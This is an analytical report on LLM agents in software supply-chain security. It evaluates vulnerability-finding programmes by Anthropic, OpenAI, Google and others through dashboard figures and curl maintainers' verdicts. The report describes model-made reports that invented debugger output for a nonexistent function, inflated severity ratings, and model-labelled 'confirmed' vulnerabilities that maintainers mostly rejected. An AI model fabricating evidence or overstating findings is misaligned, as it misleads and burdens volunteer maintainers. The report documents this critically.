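# LLM agents in software supply-chain security: suitable tasks and the reliability of their findings

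## The software supply chain, LLM agents and what counts as a finding

A software supply chain is everything that goes into making and delivering software, including the components, the tools that assemble them, and the people and services that write, store and publish them. Most commercial products contain open-source components, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and those components rely on others. A company that runs a web shop may have written only a small part of the shop's code. Supply-chain security means checking that the rest is sound and that nobody has tampered with it on its way to the company.

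Much of that work is reading code, vulnerability reports and logs to decide what they mean for a particular product, then writing down the answer. Large language models (LLMs) read code and prose quickly, so developers and security teams now give parts of the job to agents, which are LLMs that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

### From author to product

A small JavaScript library formats dates. Its maintainer, the person responsible for it, writes a change and sends it to a source repository, a server that keeps the code and its history. A build pipeline (often called CI/CD) then automatically tests the code, packs it and uploads the package to a registry. A registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is a public store from which developers download packages. A developer at a company lists the library as a dependency, a component that the company's product needs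 in order to work, and the company's own pipeline fetches the library and builds it into the product.

Attackers can compromise software at every step of the supply chain. SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security now at version 1.2, labels these threats A to I, and its *Supply chain threats* gives an example of each. Some threats come from the people who write the code. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that sent funds to the contractor, which a second reviewer could have caught. In another case, attackers broke into the server that hosted the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes.

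The build pipeline is harder to watch. At SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, attackers planted a program on the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build, so a reviewer who read only the stored source would have missed it. Around 18,000 organisations received the compromised software. After the build stage, attackers can tamper with distribution. One used leaked credentials to upload a doctored file to the storage from which users of Codecov, a code-testing service, downloaded it. Attackers also publish packages under names that closely resemble popular ones, hoping that developers will choose them by mistake. Finally, users may deploy a sound component without changing its default password.

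In SLSA's threat model, each dependency has its own supply chain, with the same threats from A to I. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled a harmless-looking dependency and published a malicious version of it with no matching change in the source code. Anyone who reviewed the repository would have read different code from what users installed. Likewise, an agent's verdict on a repository does not apply to the package in the registry unless someone has checked that the two match.

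On July 11, 2026, an attacker published version 8.14.0 of jscrambler, an existing npm package, containing a program that steals credentials. The program ran during installation, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026), so even developers who installed that version and never used it were exposed. It collected cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallet data and the configuration files of AI coding tools. Three weeks later, an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and put malware into keyv and eight related packages, according to the security company Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026).

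Plenty of supply-chain trouble involves no attacker at the start. The Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021 was a mistake in Log4j, a logging library that sat inside a great many companies' products. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to cause harm, which most bugs are not. Three kinds of record help companies keep track of them:

- A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It describes the flaw and usually names the versions that contain it.
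- An SBOM (software bill of materials) lists the components in a product.
- A VEX statement tells other people's software, in machine-readable form, whether a known vulnerability affects a given product.

Suppose a CVE appears for version 2.1 of the date library. The company searches its SBOM and finds version 2.1 in the web shop. If the SBOM is right, the shop contains the flawed code, but it may never call the flawed function, or may call it only with dates that its own server produces. Somebody has to work out whether the flaw affects the shop, and the VEX statement records the answer. The search can also give a wrong result, since SBOMs are often incomplete or list components that the product does not use. In July 2026 US security agencies and their foreign partners published a new list of the minimum an SBOM should contain, replacing one from 2021.

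### Agents, scanners and single questions

The established tool for most of this is the rule-based scanner, which compares code, or a list of component versions, with rules that people have written. It is cheap to run, it gives the same result every time, and an engineer can trace each alert to a specific rule. However, it cannot report a problem for which nobody wrote a rule, and it flags a vulnerable version even where the surrounding code makes the flaw harmless.

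A developer can also paste a function into a chat window and ask a model whether the code has a flaw. The model then has only that function and what it learned in training. If another file checks the input before it reaches the function, the model cannot find that out.

An agent does have the means. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe the difference as a loop in which the agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next one. With the date library, an agent might suspect that a very long date string crashes the parser. It searches the code for every call to the parser and finds one that passes user input straight through. It writes and runs a test with a long string. If nothing crashes, it reads the output, notices a length limit it had overlooked, and either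 drops the suspicion or tries something else.

Their literature review, published in August 2026, covers 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and found that researchers use the word "agent" loosely. The agents also had different tools. They could look up documentation in 38 of the papers, use a command line in 19, search code in 17, use a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running risky code) in 17, and use a debugger in only 4. It is therefore worth asking of any published result whether the agent could run the software it judged or only read it.

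There is some evidence that the loop improves the answers. On JitVul, a benchmark of 879 CVEs, agents that alternated reasoning with tool use did better than the same kind of model with a plain prompt. But only 9 of the 100 papers compare an agent with a plain model, so the size of the gain is uncertain for most tasks.

The loop can also produce different results from two runs on the same code, a problem that scanners mostly avoid. VulnGPT, one of the systems in the review, gave findings that changed from run to run when its developers repeated identical queries. Only 18 of the papers measure consistency of any kind.

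### Claims and the evidence attached to them

A finding is a claim that an agent returns about software. The simplest is that a particular piece of code has a flaw. An agent that examines a package returns a verdict of malicious or harmless, and one that checks whether a CVE affects a product returns affected or not affected. A patch is also a finding, because whoever submits it is claiming that the change removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. After an attack, an agent may return a timeline, which is a series of claims about what happened and when.

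Each claim should come with evidence, and the two are easy to confuse because the same model usually writes both. If an agent claims that a parser crashes on long input, a long explanation of why it must crash adds very little, since a model can write one just as fluently when it is wrong. A line number helps because a reader can check the code there. The recorded output of a run helps more, provided the agent really ran the code. The best evidence is a reproducer, a small input or test that triggers the fault when someone else runs it.

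Some developers build a separate check into the system. RepoAudit, which searches whole repositories for bugs, accepts a bug report only if its validator finds that the program could follow the path the report describes. This is still unusual. Nie and colleagues found a separate critic, verifier or judge in 15 of the 100 papers they examined.

A finding is only a candidate until somebody checks it. Triage is deciding whether a candidate is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. The maintainer generally does this for open-source components.

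### Counting right and wrong answers

An agent's yes-or-no verdicts can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a finding that is wrong, such as an alarm about a harmless package. A false negative is a real problem that the agent missed. Here is an invented example in which an agent examines 1,000 packages, 50 of them malicious:

| | Package is malicious | Package is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flags it | 40 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) |
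| Agent passes it | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 930 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of findings that are right. It uses only the top row, and here it is 40/60, or 67%. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of real problems that the agent found. It uses only the left column, and here it is 40/50, or 80%. The base rate, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), is the share of everything examined that is a real problem, here 50/1,000, or 5%.

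People sometimes confuse precision with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless packages that the agent flags (FP / (FP + TN)). In this example, the false-positive rate is only 20/950, or about 2%, yet a third of the alarms are false. That share grows much larger when malicious packages are rarer.

RepoAudit's precision was 78.4%, at a cost of about $2.54 per project. Even with the validator, roughly one report in five was wrong. An engineer with a dozen reports to read could probably tolerate that error rate.

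Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can check the agent's reports. Recall is harder to measure, because it depends on how many flaws the agent missed (the bottom-left cell), and in real use nobody knows that number. Researchers therefore test agents on software whose flaws they already know, but this leaves open how well the agents would find other kinds of flaws.

Of the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 34 report precision, recall or a score that combines them, and 51 report whether the agent completed a task, for example whether its patch passed the tests. Task completion suits patches better than the two-by-two table does, since a patch can fix a vulnerability and still break a feature that customers use. It is a weaker measure for search-like tasks, because one success doesn't show how many false alarms came with it.

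### The tasks along the chain

Most searches for unknown flaws take place at the source repository, and most searches for malicious packages at the registry. The company has to judge whether a known vulnerability matters, because that depends on how its product uses the component. Patches go to the component's repository, and the company then upgrades to the repaired version. Incident responders start from a compromised machine or product and work backwards, while auditors want records from the whole chain, such as who reviewed a change and which pipeline built the release.

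Researchers have covered these tasks unevenly. In the review, where one paper can count under several tasks, 32 of the 100 papers deal with detecting vulnerabilities, 13 with investigating incidents and 6 with generating patches. Two deal with malware analysis, and one of those is about getting malicious Android apps past detectors. Only one system produces VEX justifications, using a product's SBOM, source code and documentation. Nie and colleagues name supply-chain security, asset inventory and long-running compliance checks among the areas that have received much less systematic treatment.

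Part of that gap may come from how they searched. Their keywords included "vulnerability detection", "penetration testing" and "malware detection" but nothing about packages, dependencies or supply chains. They also followed citations from the first 48 papers, which will have picked up some of what the keywords missed. They excluded work that exists only as a preprint, and most companies do not publish in peer-reviewed venues. The counts are therefore a reasonable guide to where academic effort has gone, but a poor guide to how security teams already use agents.

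Tasks as different as these can be compared by their inputs, their outputs, and how someone would notice a wrong answer.

| Task | What goes in | What comes back | How a wrong answer would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | Source code, ideally with a way to build and run it | A claim that certain code has a flaw | The reproducer fails or the maintainer rejects the report; a missed flaw stays hidden until someone else finds it |
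| Spotting malicious packages | The package as the registry serves it | Malicious or harmless | An analyst or the package's author disputes the alarm; a missed package surfaces through its victims |
| Judging a known vulnerability | A CVE, the SBOM, the product's code | Affected or not affected, with a reason | An engineer looks into an "affected" verdict and finds no risk; a wrong "not affected" may never surface |
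| Fixing | The flaw, the code and its tests | A patch or an upgraded dependency | Tests fail or the reproducer still works; subtler damage appears after release |
| Responding to an incident | Logs, alerts, records of installed versions | A timeline and a list of affected systems | The logs contradict the timeline; a system missing from the list stays compromised |
| Gathering audit evidence | Review histories, build records, policies | Documents matched to requirements | An auditor opens the document and finds that it does not meet the requirement |

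The last column shows an asymmetry in nearly every row. Someone has to investigate a false alarm and will often discover the mistake, but nothing prompts anyone to recheck a false all-clear. An agent used mainly to dismiss things, by marking CVEs as not affected or packages as harmless, therefore makes its most serious mistakes where its users are least likely to see them. A high precision score for its alarms does not show that those mistakes are rare.

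## Finding unknown vulnerabilities in open-source components

Researchers have studied vulnerability detection more than any other supply-chain security task, and since 2025 several AI companies have also run large searches for vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes running totals of its findings and their outcomes. These totals are some of the best public evidence on how often such findings are right, but they are easy to misread because each one counts something slightly different.

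### From candidate to patch

A discovery programme starts by giving a model a project's source code and, usually, a machine on which to build and run it. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a toolkit in which Claude maps the code, starts other agents to search it, sorts their findings and writes reports. All findings at this stage are candidate vulnerabilities, and some are little more than suspicions.

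People then triage the findings. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do most of this work. A firm tries to reproduce the fault, decides whether it is a real bug and rates its severity. If the bug is real and nobody has fixed it yet, the maintainer gets a detailed report. The maintainer, who knows the project better, judges the report again and writes a patch if the flaw deserves one. Users remain exposed until they install the patch.

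Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and a way to use it to forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. With a forged certificate, a fake bank page would have looked legitimate to its visitors. The flaw now has a CVE number and a patch.

### The main programmes

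OpenAI announced an agent for this work, Aardvark, in October 2025. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the company renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. In June it launched Patch the Planet, a programme to help open-source projects with their bugs (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). As part of the programme, a group called Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in the programming language PHP. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Wiz discovered the same flaw independently, which is good evidence that the flaw was real and also shows that several teams are now searching the same code.

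OpenAI's largest published count of vulnerabilities comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 4, 2026) reports that a single run found 948 flaws of a kind that lets someone with a limited account take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Agents searched for the flaws, validated them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and generated the patches. The 948 findings have therefore passed an automated check, but kernel maintainers have not necessarily accepted them.

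Several of the people behind Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, came from the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). In November 2026, Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* described a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Such a reduction can come from discarding false findings, merging duplicates or dropping trivial bugs, so it doesn't measure precision.

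Google began offering its agent CodeMender as a managed service in July 2026. According to Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, CodeMender builds the customer's software in a sandbox and tests there whether an attacker could exploit a suspected flaw. Cornelißen (2026), who helps run KIberschutz, a much smaller German project, writes in *Glasswing* that it has produced 120 findings in 15 projects, that all of them were checked before being reported, and that 80% are now fixed.

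Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began on April 7, 2026 and has two parts. In the first, about 50 partner organisations search their own software with Mythos Preview. By late May they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot check most of these results. The second part is Anthropic's own search of open-source projects, which has a public record.

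### Anthropic's figures of November 2, 2026

Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals on its disclosure dashboard, covering a year of findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Each separate crash or suspected flaw, before any triage |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside firm has examined |
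| Judged valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firm considered real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports that reached a maintainer after the outside check |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports that Anthropic sent without that check |
| All reports | 5,087 | The sum of the two rows above, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded in some way |
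| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainers have released a fix |

The table follows findings along two branches, not through a single sequence of stages. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but fewer than a third had gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the rest are duplicates that need no report, but many are real bugs that Anthropic and the firms have not had the capacity to report.

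Of the reports that maintainers received, 63% had not gone through the outside check. Anthropic's general rule, set out in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is that a human researcher reviews and confirms each finding before it is sent. But some maintainers ask for all findings without waiting for review. On October 8 Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suited to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

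### What the 94.2% counts

What Anthropic calls its true positive rate, 94.2% (6,009 divided by 6,376), is precision, although statisticians normally use that term for recall. It covers only findings that a firm has reviewed.

Estimating how many flaws Claude misses requires tests on known flaws, such as the academic benchmark CyberGym. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

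Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate so that a finding counts as a true positive if the firm confirmed that the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it. This includes "won't fix" bugs, which the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because ordinary use never reaches the faulty code or because the project never promised to defend against that kind of attack. Anthropic's reason is that the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report, so nobody yet knows what the maintainer will do. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can be mistaken.

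Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission, examined 97 findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reported that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anthropic's definition of a true positive includes duplicates, so 96 of the 97 findings (99%) qualified, but only 88% were useful to a maintainer who wants to hear only about new problems. The headline figure of 94.2% has no similar breakdown, so the share useful to such a maintainer could be slightly or much lower.

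### Why the rate does not extend to the other candidates

The firms did not review a random sample of Claude's 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic asks them to put critical and high-severity findings first. The 94.2% validity rate therefore can't be applied to all the candidates to estimate that Claude found nearly 36,000 real flaws.

The published numbers show how strong that preference was. In May, Claude rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates (27%) as high or critical. The November dashboard compares severity ratings for 1,868 reviewed findings, of which Claude had rated 1,430 (77%) as high or critical. Claude had rated only 34 of the 1,868 as low, so the firms have reviewed very few low-rated findings, at least among those in Anthropic's public record.

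Without further evidence, the share of all candidates that are valid could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are valid, to 99%, if all of them are. The true share is surely well inside those limits, but a review of the most severe findings can't determine it.

One outside result gives some reason for caution. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, 44 of which the scan had rated low. By November 9 they had assessed 25 of these and rejected 19. One project can't represent 680, and curl has its own standards for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, these findings come from the part of the list that the firms have mostly left alone, and the share not rejected was far below 94%.

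### Real but less serious

A valid finding can also have an inflated severity rating. By May, the firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4% of the total) as high or critical. Claude had rated the other 493 valid findings too high.

Maintainers with long queues use severity to decide what to work on first, so an inflated rating can delay work on a more urgent bug. As of May, 62.4% of the flaws that Claude had rated high or critical and the firms had reviewed were confirmed as serious. Anthropic multiplied that share by the 6,202 candidates with high or critical ratings to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This is more defensible than applying the 94.2% figure to all candidates, because it stays within the group that the firms were sampling. It still assumes that the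 findings they had reviewed were typical of that group.

In the November figures, Claude and the firms gave exactly the same rating in 88% of the 1,868 cases, and the firms kept 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings at one of those two levels. This does not mean Claude's judgement improved from 62% to 96%, because the comparison covers only findings in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of what it has reported or plans to report. Invalid findings would mostly have been dropped before reaching the ledger, and many downgraded ones may have been too, since Anthropic reports serious bugs first.

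Maintainers have given lower severity ratings than the firms. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainer. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have access to when it rates a finding. That probably explains part of the gap, but the person reading the report still gets a rating that may be too high by the project's rules.

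### VulnCheck's objections

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, published the harshest of the reviews, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a week after the November update. In it, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who has followed Glasswing since its launch, counts 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026 up to then. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. These numbers are relevant to how much the programme has achieved, but they are weak evidence about the accuracy of its findings, because a real flaw may never get a CVE, and attackers may never exploit one that was fixed in time.

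The objections to the ledger are more to the point. Here they are beside Anthropic's definitions.

| Figure | VulnCheck's objection | Anthropic's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% true positives | The rate has risen since May, although duplicates and withdrawals far outnumber fixes | The share of firm-reviewed findings that are real, including duplicates and "won't fix" bugs |
| 1,654 duplicates | While findings wait, other people find and fix the same flaws | The same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings |
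| 419 withdrawn | Their number casts doubt on the true positive rate | Anthropic retracted the finding, matched it to a known issue, or edited the entry and listed it anew |
| 217 fixed, against 629 patched | Only 15 more fixes since September | For the 629: a maintainer released a fix after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied |

VulnCheck's explanation of the duplicates does not fit the definition, because if an outsider had found the bug first, Anthropic would list the entry as withdrawn or give it a different label. (VulnCheck counts 1,670 duplicates in one place and 1,654 in another.) The worry behind the objection is still reasonable, since in September Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them anything.

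Anthropic had also been reporting the same bugs more than once. In early October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. By November 2 its dashboard showed 3,225, and Anthropic attributes the drop to duplicates it stopped counting and some findings it withdrew. A volunteer might have had to read each of those extra reports. Duplicates also make up 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If the unreported candidates contain a similar share, the 37,966 include thousands of repeats, even though Anthropic means to count each flaw once.

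All of this is compatible with a true positive rate of 94.2%. The rate covers findings that a firm has reviewed, and it counts duplicates as valid. Garrity is right that it can rise without an increase in useful new findings, but that follows from how the rate is defined, not from an arithmetic error.

### Why one count has 217 fixes and the other 629

VulnCheck counted 217 ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's 629 is a separate total on the dashboard. Cornelißen, who compared the two, treats the 217 as part of the 629.

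The rest of the ledger supports that reading. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's full breakdown: besides duplicates and withdrawals, there were 4,866 findings with the maintainers, 193 that Anthropic had yet to report, and the 217 fixed. Adding the 4,866 and the 217 gives 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's 5,087 reports. The ledger and the dashboard therefore seem to cover the same reports, and about 400 that Anthropic counts as patched apparently still have the status "disclosed" in the ledger. (The article also describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated. That is too generous, since the ledger includes reports that Anthropic sent without outside review.)

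The reason the status lags is less clear. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and withholds most details of a finding until the agreed embargo ends. Either practice could delay the change to "fixed", but Anthropic's definitions don't show whether either does. Garrity noticed the same gap in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger properly.

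Over two months, maintainers fixed 15 flaws according to the ledger, which makes the programme look stalled, but 208 according to the dashboard. The dashboard is the better guide to the number of patches because Anthropic defines its total as a count of released fixes. Even so, 629 patches amount to only 12% of the reports.

### What slow patching shows

That 12% does not measure precision. A patch is good evidence that a maintainer took the report seriously, or at least that the code had a fault worth repairing. The absence of a patch is much harder to interpret, because the report may be wrong, describe a real but trivial bug, or be correct but unread. An acknowledgement is also weak evidence, since Anthropic counts any response as one, including a refusal.

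In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches so far. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they have before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Some patches come out without a public notice, so Anthropic may miss them. And maintainers were already so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason is now weaker for the older reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted totals as of May 22 of 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches in the November figures were for those 1,596 reports, most of the reports would still lack a patch more than five months later, unless Anthropic has since removed a large part of them as duplicates.

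Maintainer overload is the better-supported explanation. Companies that used Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, which ran on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They were repairing their own code with paid staff, whereas most open-source fixes depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with an outside reporter. A serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, so even a perfectly accurate set of several thousand reports would keep volunteers busy for a long time. But false and duplicate reports also take up volunteers' time, and distinguishing between the two causes requires maintainers' verdicts on individual reports, not just the patch count.

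Maintainers will soon have less time to address reported flaws before Anthropic publishes the details. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. Unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner have no fixed deadline until Anthropic has validated them.

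## What maintainers concluded when they checked the reports

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, publish every vulnerability report once they have dealt with it, including the ones they reject, under the project's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. He also describes the project's verdicts on reports in blog posts and weekly emails. The published reports and his accounts are probably the fullest public record of what happens when people who know the code check AI-made findings one by one.

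### Invented reports and the end of the bounty

In April 2019 the curl project began paying for reports of real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders can report flaws privately. It had received almost 600 reports by September 2025 (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Most did not describe a security problem, and the seven maintainers on the security team quickly closed them.

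Language models made bad reports more convincing. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that attributed a crash to a function that does not exist in curl. The report included output from the debugger gdb showing the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash, but nobody had run that debugging session, and the crash does not happen. A maintainer who trusted the output would have spent time looking for a fault in nonexistent code.

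Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. The project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, which Stenberg described as an attempt to reduce the flood of reports (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). It moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, but this proved to be a mistake, and Stenberg announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

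Other people were already using AI to find real flaws in curl during those months. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of December 13, 2025 that two of the week's six reports were obvious junk, but that AI tools had helped find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that, as of October 2026, invented reports had been practically gone since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. They were typically accurate and often came with a good reproducer, but they were far too long.

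Ending the bounty did not reduce the number of reports. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, a post Stenberg wrote in April, the volume doubled again after the return to HackerOne, while the share that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16%. Removing the reward for junk reports probably explains only part of that recovery, because the models were improving at about the same time.

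### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May

On May 6, 2026, curl's maintainers received a report from someone who had used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl's source code, about 178,000 lines. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the security team spent several hours reviewing them and confirmed only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team judged one to be an ordinary bug.

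The word "confirmed" came from the model. According to the method note in the scan report, agents read the files in parallel, and the main session then inspected the source again for each candidate finding. A second reading can catch a misread line, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong assumption about how people use the software, because the same model makes the same assumption both times.

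The scan report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not called vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found almost no false positives among them. So the model was mostly right about what the code did, but wrong in four out of five cases about whether it was dangerous, though five is a very small sample.

curl is also an unusually hard place to find anything. In the eight to ten months before the scan, other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes. When few vulnerabilities are left, a tool that raises false alarms at a constant rate will have lower precision, so the same model might well do better on a project that nobody had scanned before.

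### Empty results in August

Stenberg hoped that people would keep scanning curl with AI tools until the tools stopped finding new problems. By late August 2026, that seemed to have happened. In the *Daniel's week* email of August 23, Stenberg mentioned only a few reports and no newly confirmed vulnerabilities. The next day, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find any more problems and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list.

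AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, then ran that system on curl. By the following day it had sent 29 reports. Within days the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities and given them CVE numbers, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. All six were low severity. AISLE says the maintainers judged one of the other reports a false positive and the rest valid minor bugs.

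Stanislav Fort is a co-founder of AISLE, so this is a vendor's account of its own success. The central facts don't depend on the vendor, though, because Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE ran its system, and curl's maintainers decided which findings deserved a CVE. The comparison between the tools is weaker. Fort does not give the time, money or settings that went into each scan. The project had also been fixing what the earlier tools found, which left them less to find on a later pass. (AISLE had scanned curl before too, but says it had improved its system over the summer.)

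Three weeks later, on September 15, the maintainers received a report of a serious memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a common web protocol. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner (Stenberg, 2026, *A UAF turned RCE*). This time the maintainers confirmed the error within hours and rated it High. They had published only two other flaws at that level since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

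This flaw had been in every curl release since February 2025 (The Hacker News, *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution*, 2026). It was therefore in the code in May, when the Mythos scan report listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and counted zero memory-safety vulnerabilities, and in August, when Mythos and Codex Security found nothing. AISLE's 29 reports seem to have missed it too, since the company describes everything in them as low severity or less.

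An empty result shows that one tool, with one model and one set of instructions, reported nothing new about one version of the code. If the tool has already found many flaws in the same project, it has probably run out of easy ones, and the maintainers may do better to try something else. But an empty result can't show that the code is free of vulnerabilities, or even that the remaining ones are minor. Estimating how many are left requires knowing the tool's recall on similar code. A list of areas "covered" doesn't provide that, because it is only unverified model output.

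A different tool can find much more. AISLE later audited curl at Stenberg's request and says the audit produced 18 of the 24 CVEs published with the October release.

### Forty-five reports in November

Curl's maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner because of the High-severity discovery, Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of November 14, 2026. The first batch arrived on November 5 and contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 findings that the tool classed as ordinary bugs. Over the following days, he wrote, the maintainers reached an initial verdict on each of the 45.

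The maintainers confirmed five of the reports, or 11%, as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. In the last case, the tool recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with an inferior version, which would have introduced the vulnerability it was warning about.

The three batches can be compared, but the figures for AISLE are the company's own and cover only the first few days of review.

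| Batch | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In November, 41 of the 45 OSS Scanner reports (91%) described a real fault. Earlier in the year, about 43% of curl's usual reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs. If roughly another 15% were vulnerabilities, as in April, only about six in ten of the usual reports described a real fault. OSS Scanner was better than other reporters at finding faults but somewhat worse at judging which ones mattered for security.

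The 11% depends partly on the project's threshold for calling a fault a vulnerability, which the maintainers had been raising. Stenberg writes that they now class more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs where they would once have rated them Low. Some of the 36 might therefore have received a CVE a few months earlier, but nobody has published how many. The 91% is unaffected because it counts faults whether they are classed as bugs or vulnerabilities.

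The maintainers also have a reason to prefer the stricter threshold, because each CVE means more work for them. However, Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that anyone can read the report and the verdict on GitHub, and that the team will reassess if somebody makes a convincing argument.

### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

A reproducer can usually show whether code misbehaves, but to decide whether the misbehaviour is a vulnerability, maintainers also need to know what an attacker would gain from it. Much of that information is not in the code.

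Suppose a reproducer crashes a date library by giving it a string a million characters long. The crash alone doesn't show whether the library has a vulnerability. If web shops pass visitors' input straight to the library, any visitor can bring a shop down, and the crash is a vulnerability. If the library's documentation tells programmers to limit the length first, the fault lies with a program that ignores this. If the string can only come from the program's own settings file, anyone able to edit that file already controls the program and gains nothing from crashing it.

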